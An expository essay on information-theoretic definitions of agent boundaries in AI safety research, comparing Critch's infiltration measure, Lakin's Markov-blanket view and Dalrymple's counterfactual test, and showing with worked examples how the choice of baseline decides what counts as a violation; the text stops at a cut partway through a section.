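# Baselines and thresholds for judging when information flow violates an agent's boundary

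## What infiltration measures and where a baseline enters

In AI safety research, an agent's boundary is whatever separates its inside from its surroundings, such as a bacterium's membrane, a person's skin and senses, or a country's border. Some researchers hope to use boundaries to define part of what it means for an AI system to be safe. An AI that left people's boundaries intact would not poison them or rewire their brains, and its designers could require this without first working out everything people want. To do so, they need an exact definition of a boundary and of what counts as breaking through it.

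In the information-theoretic account examined here, a boundary holds when the environment influences the agent's inside only through the agent's senses. Influence by any other route is infiltration, which one can measure in bits.

The number of bits that enter an agent is not enough to show that its boundary was violated. A vaccination and a poisoning both put something inside a person that did not come in through the eyes or ears, but only the poisoning is an assault. Telling them apart requires a baseline to compare the actual flow with and a threshold for how much flow is too much. Researchers have proposed several baselines, and which acts count as violations depends on which baseline is used.

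### Critch's model

Andrew Critch gives the formal definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). At each time step t, the world has a complete state, Wₜ. These states form a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. The starting probabilities and transition probabilities together determine a probability distribution over entire histories of the world. Critch writes φ for a distribution over histories.

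Next Critch splits the state into four parts:

- V, the "viscera", is the agent's inside.
- A, the active boundary, consists of those features of the boundary that the inside mostly controls. These are the agent's actions.
- P, the passive boundary, consists of the features that the environment mostly controls. These are its perceptions.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

The four parts cover the whole state without overlapping. They need not be regions of space. For a person, V might be the state of the brain, P the activity of the retinas and eardrums, and A the movements of the hands and mouth.

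The influences among the four variables can be drawn as two columns, one for time t and one for time t+1, with an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. Sixteen arrows are possible, and a perfect boundary lacks four of them. No arrow runs from E to the next V or the next A, so the environment does not directly affect the agent's inside or its actions. No arrow runs from V to the next E or the next P either, so the inside affects the world only through actions and does not directly set the agent's perceptions. Chris Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, illustrates the permitted route from environment to inside with a light that activates the eye, which then sends signals to the brain, so the light does not set the brain's state directly.

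Scott Garrabrant, who had worked on a related formalism, objected in the comments on Critch's post to the way the model divides the boundary into an active part (A) and a passive part (P). Critch replied that one could assign each feature to A or P with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors. Garrabrant still expected some parts of a boundary to seem under the control of both sides, or of neither. How such parts are assigned affects what counts as infiltration. In a handshake, for example, the other person's grip affects the pressure in the agent's hand. If that pressure belongs to A, the grip is infiltration, but if it belongs to P, the grip reaches the agent through perception and doesn't count as infiltration.

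The model also simplifies time by using a single global clock. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), an exchange between Lakin and David Dalrymple, a safety researcher who writes as davidad, Dalrymple calls this clock "clearly inadequate" and would prefer a partial order recording which events can cause which.

### Counting the bits

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing tells you, on average, about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in the next room, a display on your wall shows the result, and you copy it into a notebook. Anyone who reads the notebook learns how the coin landed, so the mutual information between the notebook and the coin is one bit, the amount you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

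Conditional mutual information measures how much you learn about one thing from another when you already know a third. Someone who has seen the display learns nothing more about the coin from the notebook, so the mutual information between the notebook and the coin, given the display, is zero.

In a second version of the story, the display shows random static, and an intruder who saw the coin slips in and writes the result in the notebook. The display now reveals nothing about the coin, but the notebook still reveals the result, so the conditional mutual information is one bit. If the intruder writes the wrong result one time in ten, it drops to about 0.53 bits. The coin represents the environment, the display represents perception, and the notebook represents the agent's inside, so the one bit and the 0.53 bits are amounts of infiltration.

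Critch's formula applies this to all four variables at every time step:

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Mut stands for mutual information, and the bar means "given". Infiltration at one step is how much the agent's inside and actions at the next step, Vₜ₊₁ and Aₜ₊₁, reveal about the current environment, Eₜ, to someone who already knows the agent's current inside, actions and perceptions, Vₜ, Aₜ and Pₜ. Agg combines the steps into a single number, and every probability in the calculation comes from φ. Critch also defines the reverse flow, exfiltration, in which the inside affects the world other than through the agent's actions, as when somebody reads a person's mind.

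Infiltration can also be understood as a prediction error, which gives a reason to care about it. Critch describes an agent by a decision rule that takes the present V, A and P, but not E, and returns probabilities for the next V and A. Such a rule can describe the agent perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Suppose we measure a rule's error by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard score for how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The error of the best possible rule at a given step then equals the infiltration at that step. Infiltration is therefore the part of the agent's next move that cannot be predicted from V, A and P alone, but could be if E were also known.

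### What the number can hide

Conditional mutual information can't be metered like a fluid, though the phrase "information flow" suggests it can. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) point out in *Information Flows?* that conditioning on a variable removes information that two sources both carry and adds information that they carry only in combination, so it is different from subtracting the variable's influence.

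Both effects show up in the notebook example. If the display works properly again and the intruder still writes the correct result in the notebook, infiltration is zero, because anyone who knows the display already knows how the coin landed. The measure therefore doesn't detect a forged memory that matches what the agent would have seen.

The opposite effect occurs when the notebook already holds a random 0 or 1 and the intruder flips it whenever the coin lands heads. The new entry alone gives no information about the coin, but the old and new entries together determine it, so the formula yields one bit. James and colleagues use an example of the same form to argue that such a bit belongs to the two sources jointly, and that it is a mistake to call it a transfer from one of them. This seems right as a point about the word "flow". But it does little to weaken infiltration as a measure of intrusion,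 and is less worrying than the forged memory, because someone outside still decides whether to flip the entry.

The count also depends on which variables one takes the boundary to be. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated chemical spots that grow, compete and divide, and measured how strongly the concentration inside a spot depended on the concentration just outside. With nothing held fixed, the dependence was 0.075 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It rose to 0.130 nats given the chemical flux across the spot's edge, but fell to 0.061 given the concentration at the edge. Conditioning on the flux increases the dependence because the flux reflects the difference between the two sides, so once you know it, learning one side tells you about the other. Pearson compared inside and outside at a single moment, whereas Critch's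 formula measures dependence one step ahead, so the figures do not carry over. But with either measure, two observers who model the same membrane with different variables can disagree about whether the boundary screens anything off.

Measured flow can also depend on the resolution at which the variables are recorded. In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) studied deterministic systems with continuous variables. Under mild assumptions, the conditional mutual information in such a system is either zero or infinite, so a faint influence and an overwhelming one both give infinity. Bian and Bollt get a finite value by dividing the variables into cells, but that value depends on the number of cells. For a simple map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, a grid of 300 cells gives about 7.2 bits and a grid of 600 gives about 8.2, although the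 system is the same. Adding noise also makes the value finite, but they show that for maps of this family it then depends only on the noise level, not on the map.

Critch's transitions may be random, so infiltration need not be infinite. But Critch's states describe the world in full detail. Any practical measurement would have to use a less detailed description, and a figure in bits means little unless we know which description was used.

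### Crossing and violation

Suppose those difficulties are solved and everyone agrees on the number of bits. A crossing is any flow that counts as infiltration, and a violation is a crossing that is unacceptable by some standard.

Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, open their membranes to each other and exchange DNA, material from outside enters each cell. Critch counts this as a crossing but not a violation, because each cell's own decision rule keeps operating and opens the membrane.

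*«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) gives a more everyday example. An electrician comes to repair your wiring, and you have agreed to let them affect your home through the repairs. The boundary here is the scope of the job, which is looser than the V, A, P and E of the formula. If the electrician overhears you discussing a television series on the phone and jokes about it, the joke is outside that scope but bothers nobody. You would object strongly, though, if the electrician rigged your thermostat to send messages from your email account. Critch even thinks small crossings that turn out to be harmless can be somewhat comforting.

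Lakin uses the words differently, defining a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's boundary, with no further test. But Lakin also grants that real people leak all the time. For example, viruses drift in on the air, and brain waves radiate out. Taken literally, the definition implies that everyone alive is suffering a violation at every moment. Any other reading needs a further standard to decide which infiltration counts as a violation.

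### The choices left open

Critch's formula takes φ, a distribution over world histories, as an input but provides no way to choose it. The same physical event can score differently under different distributions, so the choice of φ partly determines the result. The formula also leaves open how to aggregate over time. Critch mentions an average, a discounted average and a maximum, which differ greatly in how they weigh a single sharp intrusion against a slow, steady one.

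The threshold for a violation is also an open question. Critch suggests that an AI that has done "too much" will often have violated the boundary of some living system, but gives no number. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* used toxins to illustrate the difficulty, asking whether the carbon dioxide in one person's breath violates another's boundary, or whether a little alcohol does, or a lot.

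Some work on detecting agents does use a cut-off. In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Gunnar Zarncke (2025) searches simulated data for groups of variables that behave like agents. Zarncke observes that every real boundary leaks, and must leak for the agent to learn anything, so the search tolerates a small amount ε of leftover mutual information. That ε is meant to help detect agents, not to judge whether anyone has wronged them, and a value that suits the first purpose may be useless for the second.

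The remaining choice is what to compare the measured flow with. Researchers on side effects have faced a similar question for years. They design impact measures, which are penalties on how far an AI system changes the world. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises that literature, its methods typically set a baseline, often the course of events in which the system takes no action, and penalise departures from it. Carried over to boundaries and joined by proposals from the boundaries literature, the candidates are these:

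- **Zero flow.** Any infiltration at all is a violation.
- **The starting state.** Compare the flow with the world as it was when the acting system was switched on.
- **Inaction.** Compare it with the world as it would be had the system done nothing from the start.
- **Stepwise inaction.** Compare it with the world as it would be had the system done nothing in place of its last action. This baseline appears in Krakovna and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.
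- **The expected environment.** Compare it with the conditions that the agent, or agents like it, normally meet. Dalrymple reasons in this way about "operating conditions" in a reply to Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*.
- **Consent or duty.** Ask whether the agent agreed to the flow, or whether somebody owed it to the agent to prevent it.

Several of these baselines fit one template: an act is a violation if infiltration under the actual distribution φ exceeds infiltration under a reference distribution φ₀ by more than the threshold. For the inaction baseline, φ₀ describes the histories in which the system stays idle. For the expected-environment baseline, it describes ordinary surroundings. The zero-flow baseline needs no φ₀ because it compares infiltration with zero. Consent and duty fit the template badly. A surgeon's incision and a stabbing might let in equally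 many bits, but the patient agreed to the incision, and the formula doesn't include that agreement.

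## The view that zero flow is the only standard needed

Zero is the simplest baseline because if all infiltration counts as a violation, nobody has to work out what would have happened otherwise or what the agent agreed to. Chris Lakin comes closest to holding this view, since he counts all infiltration across a human's boundary as a violation. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* treats the boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. For a person, the blanket consists of perceptions and actions.

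### The case for zero

Lakin's working hypothesis is that most, and perhaps all, of the active harm an AI could do to people is forcibly breaking the causal separation between a person and their environment, whether physically, as in murder, or informationally, as in unilateral mind control. If the hypothesis holds, engineers could write a safety requirement without listing every harm. They would need to find each person's Markov blanket and keep the AI from crossing it.

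Critch's main reason for preferring this standard to a requirement about preferences is that boundaries are more objective. Other people have to infer a person's preferences from behaviour, and two observers of the same behaviour can reach different conclusions. Critch argues that different observers can often detect a boundary just by counting bits of mutual information. A commenter objected that preferences are physical facts too, and that they are visible in a program with readable source code. But the commenter granted that this is unusual, and that when preferences are hidden inside a boundary, the boundary is easier to verify.

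Objectivity matters to Critch because parties who want different things still have to deal with each other. In a passage marked as speculation, *«Boundaries», Part 3a* suggests that colonies of arbitrary living systems will tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries. Mutual information and causation mean the same thing to every party, unlike a rule based on one party's peculiar tastes. Critch suspects there is a theorem here but does not prove one. The nearest real example in the post is the Belmont Report, the American ethical guidelines for research on human subjects. Critch regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and the guidelines require it to respect the autonomy of individual people.

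All real boundaries leak, which is the obvious difficulty for this view. Lakin answers that organisms work to reduce the leakage. A bacterium takes things in through its gates and ion channels but works to keep anything from piercing its membrane, and Lakin would buy better immunity to viruses if it were cheap. Zero is therefore less arbitrary than any other number, because agents themselves are trying to reach it, even if none ever do.

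### Harmless crossings, and harms that cross nothing

Critch accepts that some crossings are not wrong, such as when paramecia open their membranes to each other. His model uses zero infiltration to define a perfect boundary, not to decide which conduct is permissible. An organism can survive a crossing as a decision-maker, but only if infiltration is not too large over the period in question and nothing that happens along the way ruins the decision rule's ability to describe the organism later.

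Another commenter on Critch's post asked how the theory should treat a baby, which grows inside its mother and acquires boundaries gradually over years. Nearly everything a fetus receives from its mother arrives without passing through its senses, so under a strict zero standard, even a healthy pregnancy would violate the fetus's boundary throughout.

The standard also misses some serious harms. Infiltration excludes whatever enters through perception, so an AI could persuade someone to ruin their life while measured infiltration stays at zero. A commenter on Lakin's post thought it little help to know that an attacker can hijack you only through your senses. The commenter added that an agent that models a hostile environment in enough detail may end up running the hostile computation itself, and that against a superintelligent environment, the only responsible course might be to take in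 no input for a very long time. Lakin agreed and hoped that a later proposal would deal with the problem. The original definition seems unable to, since it exempts perception. Even Lakin's example of mind control counts as a violation only if the controller bypasses the senses.

### The distribution behind the zero

These cases concern which routes into the agent should count. A more basic problem is that the zero standard still depends on a baseline. Infiltration depends on φ, the distribution over world histories, and a flow that is zero under one distribution may be large under another.

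A made-up example, not from Critch or Lakin, shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent's inside, V, is a single bit that reads 0 each day unless an intruder sets it to 1. The environment, E, is also a single bit, which is 1 on days when the intruder comes and 0 on other days, so V = E. The intruder comes each day with probability q, independently of the other days, and the agent's senses give no warning.

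Infiltration per day is then the entropy of q, which measures how uncertain one is, on average, about whether the intruder will come:

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

If the intruder comes half the time (q = 0.5), infiltration is 1 bit. It is 0.47 bits at q = 0.1 and 0.08 bits at q = 0.01. If the intruder comes every day (q = 1), infiltration is zero, the same as if the intruder never came.

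This happens because mutual information depends on variation. If E never changes, V provides no information about it. The formula is also symmetric between days with and without a break-in, so an intruder who comes on 99 days in 100 produces the same 0.08 bits per day as one who comes on 1 day in 100. Over 100 days, an intruder who comes half the time breaks in about 50 times and produces 100 bits, while a daily intruder breaks in 100 times and produces none.

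Critch's reading of infiltration as a prediction error leads to the same result. The rule "the bit becomes 1 every day" describes this agent perfectly, so the intruder's work counts as part of the agent's own decision rule. By this measure, if somebody injects a person with a sedative every morning, the person's boundary is intact and the sedation is attributed to their own metabolism.

A defender of the zero standard could reply that no real intrusion is perfectly regular. Critch's variables describe the world in full detail, so small variations in the sedative dose would keep the measured flow above zero. That is true, but the measured flow would reflect how irregular the doses were, so a poisoner who gave more consistent doses would produce less of it.

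The example also weakens the argument from objectivity. Suppose one observer knows the intruder's timetable, and another knows only that the intruder comes about half the time. If each uses their own probabilities as φ, the first counts zero bits a day and the second counts one. They will agree on the number of bits once they agree on φ, but they can't decide which φ to use by counting bits.

One way to do without φ is to use the channel's capacity, the largest mutual information that any value of q could produce. In the example, capacity is 1 bit, reached at q = 0.5, and does not depend on what the intruder actually does. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) describes mutual information as the factual influence of a cause and capacity as its potential influence. Capacity does register the daily intruder, but it is also 1 bit when q = 0 and nobody ever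 comes. It measures how exposed the agent is, and anyone whose skin a needle can pierce is always exposed. Comparing the actual days with days on which no intruder came would distinguish the two cases, but that comparison uses a baseline other than zero.

### Gliders and bullets

Dalcy, a user of the forum LessWrong, ran into the same problem in 2024 with a plan to train neural networks to find Critch's boundaries. One network would split the state of a simulated world into inside, actions, perceptions and environment, and training would adjust the split to make infiltration and exfiltration small. A first experiment would test whether flows were lower in a world containing a robust moving pattern, called a glider, than in a world of random debris. Dalcy abandoned the plan, mainly because it was unclear which histories to compute the flows over.

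The glider in Dalcy's argument is a pattern in Lenia, a two-dimensional system of artificial life (Chan, 2018). Space, time and state are continuous in Lenia, and a local rule updates every point. Simulations have produced more than 400 "species" of self-sustaining patterns that resemble microscopic organisms.

Dalcy argues that a robust glider seems to have a boundary because we imagine various things happening to it, such as bullets flying at it, and it mostly stays stable. Critch's formula can capture this only if φ gives weight to histories that contain bullets. If φ covers only histories in which a lone glider drifts across an empty world in a random direction, the glider will have low infiltration, but Dalcy suspects that many other ways of dividing up the same world will too, because so little happens in it. Dalcy calls these boundaries "accidental". As with the one-bit agent at q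 = 0, nothing tests these boundaries, so low infiltration is not evidence that they would hold.

A richer φ, in which gliders meet bullets and other patterns, would rule out the accidental boundaries, but in Lenia the experimenter has to choose what goes into it. Dalcy would give little weight to starting states arranged so precisely that everything decays into noise, and admits that this judgement feels subjective. Perhaps the physical world, unlike Lenia, has one canonical φ on which all minds could agree.

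Dalcy proposes to fix this by deriving φ from the stable mechanisms of the world. If a world contains a gun that fires in random directions, φ includes histories in which gliders dodge bullets, because something in that world produces them. φ excludes histories in which the whole world dissolves into noise, because no mechanism would produce them. In practice, one would start with a causal model of these mechanisms and use interventions to test whether the boundary separates the inside from the environment.

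Dalcy has in mind a method from Google DeepMind. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on an icy floor goes left or right in search of cheese. An experimenter changes how slippery the floor is, or where the cheese tends to be, and checks whether the mouse behaves differently. More generally, the paper's algorithm draws an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first changes the second while everything else stays fixed. Lakin had also suggested causal discovery as a way for an AI to locate people's Markov blankets. When Lakin asked a member of the group behind this work whether it could find agents in the real world, the answer was roughly "possibly".

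An interventional test would expose the daily intruder. If the intruder is kept away for one day, the bit stays at 0, which reveals an arrow from E to V even though q = 1. This is an advantage over counting bits in observed histories. However, an arrow is either present or absent, and every living person has arrows running directly from the environment to the inside. The test would therefore find that nobody's boundary is perfect, which everyone in this debate already accepts. Testing whether the environment can reach inside a person also requires the experimenter to do so, unless a good enough model is available to experiment on instead.

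### Interventions need a distribution too

Saying how strong an arrow is requires a quantitative measure. There is a literature that treats information and causation together, though Dalcy found nothing interesting in a quick search for a unified treatment and guessed that boundaries would need separate measures of informational and causal separation. Simoes (2024) develops causal versions of entropy and information gain, including one that extends conditional mutual information. An older proposal by Ay and Polani, which *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) summarises, replaces observed probabilities with the probabilities that result from interventions. Their measure is the mutual information between a cause set at random and its effect.

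This does not remove the need for φ, because someone still has to choose how often to set E to each value. In Ay and Polani's formula, these frequencies come from the system. The daily intruder comes with probability 1, so the "random" setting is always E = 1 and the flow is zero again.

Janzing and colleagues instead cut the arrow and replace the input it carried with random values, drawn independently at the cause's usual frequencies. They then measure how far the new distribution is from the old one. This measure detects the forged notebook entry, which scores zero infiltration because it matches the display. If the intruder alone decides what goes into the notebook, cutting the intruder's arrow would fill it with random entries, so the measure gives the full 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues prove that conditional mutual information never exceeds their measure of causal strength, and that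 it can fall far below it when the causes are correlated. Their measure is still zero for the daily intruder, however, because E is always 1, so the replacement values are also always 1 and cutting the arrow changes nothing.

Philosophers of biology face the same problem. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) uses information theory to measure how finely a cause controls its effect, and shows that this quantity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

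### Three choices of φ

*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) examines about a dozen measures of causal strength and finds that they all need such a distribution. Two of the options it discusses are observed frequencies and a uniform distribution over interventions. Capacity adds a third, the worst case. For the one-bit agent, they give these flows in bits per day:

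| Probability that the intruder comes (q) | Observed frequencies | Uniform interventions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No column separates an intruder who never comes from one who always does.

Using observed frequencies assumes that what usually happens is the right guide to what matters. Janzing and colleagues prefer observed frequencies to capacity partly because capacity depends on the effects of rare events, which are hard to estimate from sparse data. The drawback is that a light switch's measured power over its bulb would depend on how often the residents used it.

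Genetics has a real example of the same kind. Fruit fly cells can splice the transcript of a gene called DSCAM in 38,016 ways, each of which can lead to a different protein. As Weber (2017) recounts in *Discussion Note*, Griffiths and colleagues calculated that splicing has 15.2 bits of control over the protein sequence and that DNA has 0 bits. The DNA is like the daily intruder. It scores zero because they took it to be the same in all the neurons of a fly's brain, although changing the gene would change the proteins. The 15.2 bits also depend on an assumption, made for lack of data, that all the splice variants are equally common, which Weber thinks unlikely in any actual population.

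Uniform interventions give every state of the environment the same probability. This is equivalent to a randomised experiment, so it removes the effect of common causes. A more general version fixes a large-scale property of the system and leaves everything else as random as possible. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) defends this version by arguing that it adds no arbitrary assumptions about the details.

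The uniform choice assumes that the list of states is already sensible. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* illustrates this with a plant that dies because a friend forgot to water it. The Queen of England didn't water it either, and a uniform distribution treats her watering it as no less likely than the friend doing so, which makes the friend's failure look no more important than hers. The one-bit agent has a similar problem when its environment is described more finely. If the environment has 1,000 states and the intruder is present in only one, a uniform distribution over them gives about 0.011 bits. Grouping the 999 harmless states into one gives 1 bit for the same environment.

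*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) offers some reassurance about this kind of dependence when comparing two descriptions of one system. It examines whether a coarse description can have more causal power than a detailed one. It still recommends the uniform distribution, but notes that the gains at the coarse scale also appear under other distributions. This reassurance doesn't carry over to boundaries, because a verdict about violation depends on the amount of flow, and for the daily intruder that amount goes from nothing to the maximum when φ changes.

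The worst-case measure assumes that the environment will do whatever gets the most information in. It requires no assumptions about how often each state occurs, and splitting or lumping the harmless states doesn't change it, so the environment with 1,000 states still has a capacity of 1 bit. The measure may suit someone designing a lock, but it can't be used to judge conduct, because the score is the same whether or not an intruder breaks in. The score is zero only if nothing could possibly affect the agent except through its senses.

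*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* also uses a compromise for its main results, which is to consider only states close to the actual one. If the actual state is 001, for instance, these might be just that state and the three that differ from it by one digit. For boundaries, this would mean asking how slightly different surroundings would affect the agent. This approach requires a measure of closeness, and it makes the agent's actual surroundings the reference point, which is an odd choice if they already include a daily intruder.

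### Which mechanisms count

Dalcy uses stable mechanisms to try to find a φ between bare observation and everything imaginable. Weber defends a similar idea for genes. When judging how much control a cause has, Weber counts only "biologically normal" interventions, which natural processes can produce with non-negligible probability and which are compatible with the normal functioning of the rest of the organism. A point mutation qualifies, but a hypothetical change to the genetic code after every step of protein synthesis does not.

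Weber's second condition is badly unsuited to judging boundaries. Poison is incompatible with normal functioning, so the condition would exclude from φ the events that a measure of violation has to register. Dropping the condition leaves something close to Dalcy's proposal to include whatever the world's mechanisms can plausibly produce.

That proposal gives a principled reason to leave out the empty world and the world of noise. It helps less when the mechanism is the AI system being judged. An AI that puts a sedative in a city's water every day is as stable a mechanism as the gun in Lenia. If φ includes the AI, the sedative is certain and adds almost nothing to infiltration, but infiltration does not measure what the AI does at all if φ leaves it out. Judging the AI's conduct requires a distribution with the AI's act, a distribution without it, and a way to compare the two.

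## The view that the baseline is the world without the act

David Dalrymple's definition of a boundary violation includes such a comparison. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* listed seven acts, such as distracting someone by talking or destroying their food supply, and asked which would "pierce" a membrane. Before answering for each act, Dalrymple gave a general rule that an act pierces a boundary if it counterfactually causes more prediction error in the model that assumes the boundary, relative to the best model that divides the world into the same variables but lets influences cross the boundary.

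### Comparing two models

Suppose someone slips a sedative into a person's drink. One model assumes the boundary holds, so it uses only the person's internal state, actions and perceptions to predict what they will do next. It predicts that they will stay awake. A second model can also use facts about the environment, including the sedative, and predicts that they will fall asleep. The gap between the two models' errors shows that something crossed the boundary. If a person chooses at random, the error rises equally for both models, so ordinary unpredictability does not widen the gap.

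The word "counterfactually" adds a further condition: the gap must be wider than it would have been without the act.

Unlike Critch, Dalrymple draws the boundary in a simplified causal model of the world. He sees no fundamental difference between reaching someone by sound and by touch, because his test is whether the influence takes the usual route through the senses.

Dalrymple wants to use boundaries in a larger plan. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes his 2022 "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", that there is a set of human-understandable features of how the world unfolds such that keeping them all near zero makes existential safety very likely. Extra prediction error caused by an AI is a natural candidate for such a feature, because an AI that does nothing causes none.

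### What a fixed model adds to infiltration

Dalrymple gives no formula, but a short derivation shows how his definition relates to infiltration. Write X for the agent's next inside and actions, C for its current inside, actions and perceptions, and E for the environment. Let p be the actual probabilities and r the probabilities given by the model that assumes the boundary. A model's error is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. The best rival model uses p(X | C, E), so the excess error of the boundary model is:

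avg log₂ [ p(X | C, E) / r(X | C) ] = avg log₂ [ p(X | C, E) / p(X | C) ] + avg log₂ [ p(X | C) / r(X | C) ]

The first term on the right is infiltration. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's actual behaviour from the behaviour the model predicts. If we refit r to the agent's new behaviour, the divergence disappears and only infiltration remains, as in Critch's reading of infiltration as prediction error. Dalrymple doesn't say whether refitting is allowed, but an increase in a model's error most naturally means an increase for a fixed model.

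Holding the model fixed changes the verdict on the daily intruder in the one-bit example, who produced no infiltration. Fit the boundary model to a world in which the intruder comes on 1 day in 100, and keep it fixed while the actual rate, q, varies. The results in bits per day are:

| Actual rate (q) | Infiltration | Divergence | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
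| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 |

The constant intrusion now scores 6.64 bits instead of 0. Excess error rises linearly with q, since each day with an intruder adds log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and each day without one adds about 0.01. Over 100 days, an intruder who comes half the time produces about 333 bits and a daily intruder about 664. This improves on the zero standard because a poisoner no longer gains anything by being regular.

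However, the number of bits assigned to an intrusion depends on the intrusion rate built into the model. At a rate of 1 day in 1,000, each intrusion counts as 9.97 bits. At a rate of 1 day in 2, every day counts as exactly 1 bit whether or not anyone intrudes, so the measure can't detect intrusions. At a rate of zero, a single intrusion counts as infinitely many bits. A model fitted to a dangerous neighbourhood therefore gives residents less protection than a model fitted to a quiet one.

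Divergence also doesn't show where a change came from. If a fault inside the agent set the bit to 1 every day, divergence would again be 6.64 bits, even though nobody had touched the agent. To distinguish the fault from an intrusion, we have to ask whether the error would have occurred without the intruder's act, as Dalrymple's definition requires. In the example, the daily intruder raises excess error from 0.08 to 6.64 bits, so the change in the intruder's conduct accounts for 6.56 bits a day.

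### Cures, food and concrete

Three of the commenter's cases test the definition on serious harms. In the first, a person who has a cure lets someone die without it. Dalrymple says this is "definitely not" a piercing, because failing to do something beneficial has no counterfactual impact.

Destroying all of someone's food sources without touching their body is "almost surely not" a piercing either. He concludes that an AI safety agenda needs some positive goals, such as supplying clean water and food and keeping the air breathable, as well as prohibitions.

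Encasing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably pierces their boundary. A typical person can walk to nearby streets, and a model that assumes this will make bad predictions about someone behind concrete. But Dalrymple says that if the person is already effectively a prisoner, more concrete doesn't make those predictions any worse.

The concrete case goes beyond infiltration because the failed prediction is about where the person ends up, while infiltration tracks the agent's inside and actions. The arithmetic is similar. Suppose the model gives a 99% chance that a person who sets out for the next street will get there. Once the concrete is in place, every attempt fails, and each failure has a surprisal of 6.64 bits. A man already locked in a cell also fails every time, but he would fail without the new concrete too, so the concrete adds no surprisal.

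We compare the prisoner's situation with the model of a typical person to show that it is bad, and with the world without the new concrete to show that whoever poured the concrete did not make it bad. If we fitted the model to the prisoner instead, it would predict that he stays in his cell, and we would no longer detect his original imprisonment.

A prisoner who gives up trying to leave also produces no failed predictions. To count his imprisonment, the measure has to cover attempts he could make as well as those he does. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give each possible attempt, which is the problem of choosing φ again.

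Dalrymple's verdict on food is harder to defend. Destroying a person's food causes their starvation by any ordinary counterfactual test, so Dalrymple must mean that starvation crosses no boundary. A model that includes hunger could predict a starving person quite well, but a model of typical people would also predict that they can get a meal by walking to a kitchen or a shop. Destroying the food makes that prediction fail, just as concrete makes the prediction about streets fail. It is unclear why losing the ability to walk down the road counts as a violation if losing the ability to eat does not.

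Lakin gave a different answer to both cases, saying that it depends on how far out the boundary extends. If the boundary includes property rights, destroying food could violate it. The commenter replied that their food sources belong to a farmer.

### Three worlds without the act

"Without the act" can mean the world before the act, the world in which the system never ran, or the world in which it skipped one step. The choice among these changes what the system counts as having caused.

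The starting-state baseline needs only a record of the agent's condition, whereas the other two require a claim about what would have happened, which can be hard to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a defendant who destroys a life preserver on a tug. When a crewman falls overboard and drowns, the court must determine whether anyone would have thought to use the life preserver and thrown it far enough and in time.

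If nothing else affects the agent in the meantime, the difference between its state before and after is exactly the system's effect. But this is rarely true of people, who catch colds, grow old and meet other people. The starting-state baseline records what happened to the agent well, but it is a poor way to judge who was responsible because it attributes all of these changes to the system.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) use as their baseline the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. They want a powerful AI to pursue a simple goal, such as filtering spam, without changing much else. The AI maximises U = u − μR, where u is its score on the goal, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. R measures the difference between the probability distribution over worlds given that the AI was turned on (X) and the distribution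 given that it was not (¬X). To apply this method to boundaries, one would compare the excess error given X with the excess error given ¬X.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the AI's start-up signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They use ordinary conditional probabilities, so it matters why the AI is off. A signal blocked by chance in the gas is evidence of almost nothing else about the world, whereas if the most likely reason were a regional power cut, the comparison world would contain hospitals without electricity, and an AI that harmed patients might look harmless beside it.

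They add that one could instead use counterfactual suppositions, to capture what turning the AI on causes rather than what it is evidence for. David Lewis gave the standard account of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis typically holds the past fixed until about the time of the event, then makes a small change that removes it. The blocked signal is a physical version of that change.

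The best reason to use the never-switched-on baseline is that it is complete. It counts the system's delayed effects and the combined result of many small acts, but not what would have happened anyway. Because it compares probabilities, it also excludes flukes. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter then tips a very close election. The outcome matters a great deal, but nobody could have predicted it from the breakfast, so it doesn't count as high impact. Similarly, an AI that delays someone by a minute would not be responsible if an infected mosquito bit them during that minute.

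This baseline has some difficulties of its own:

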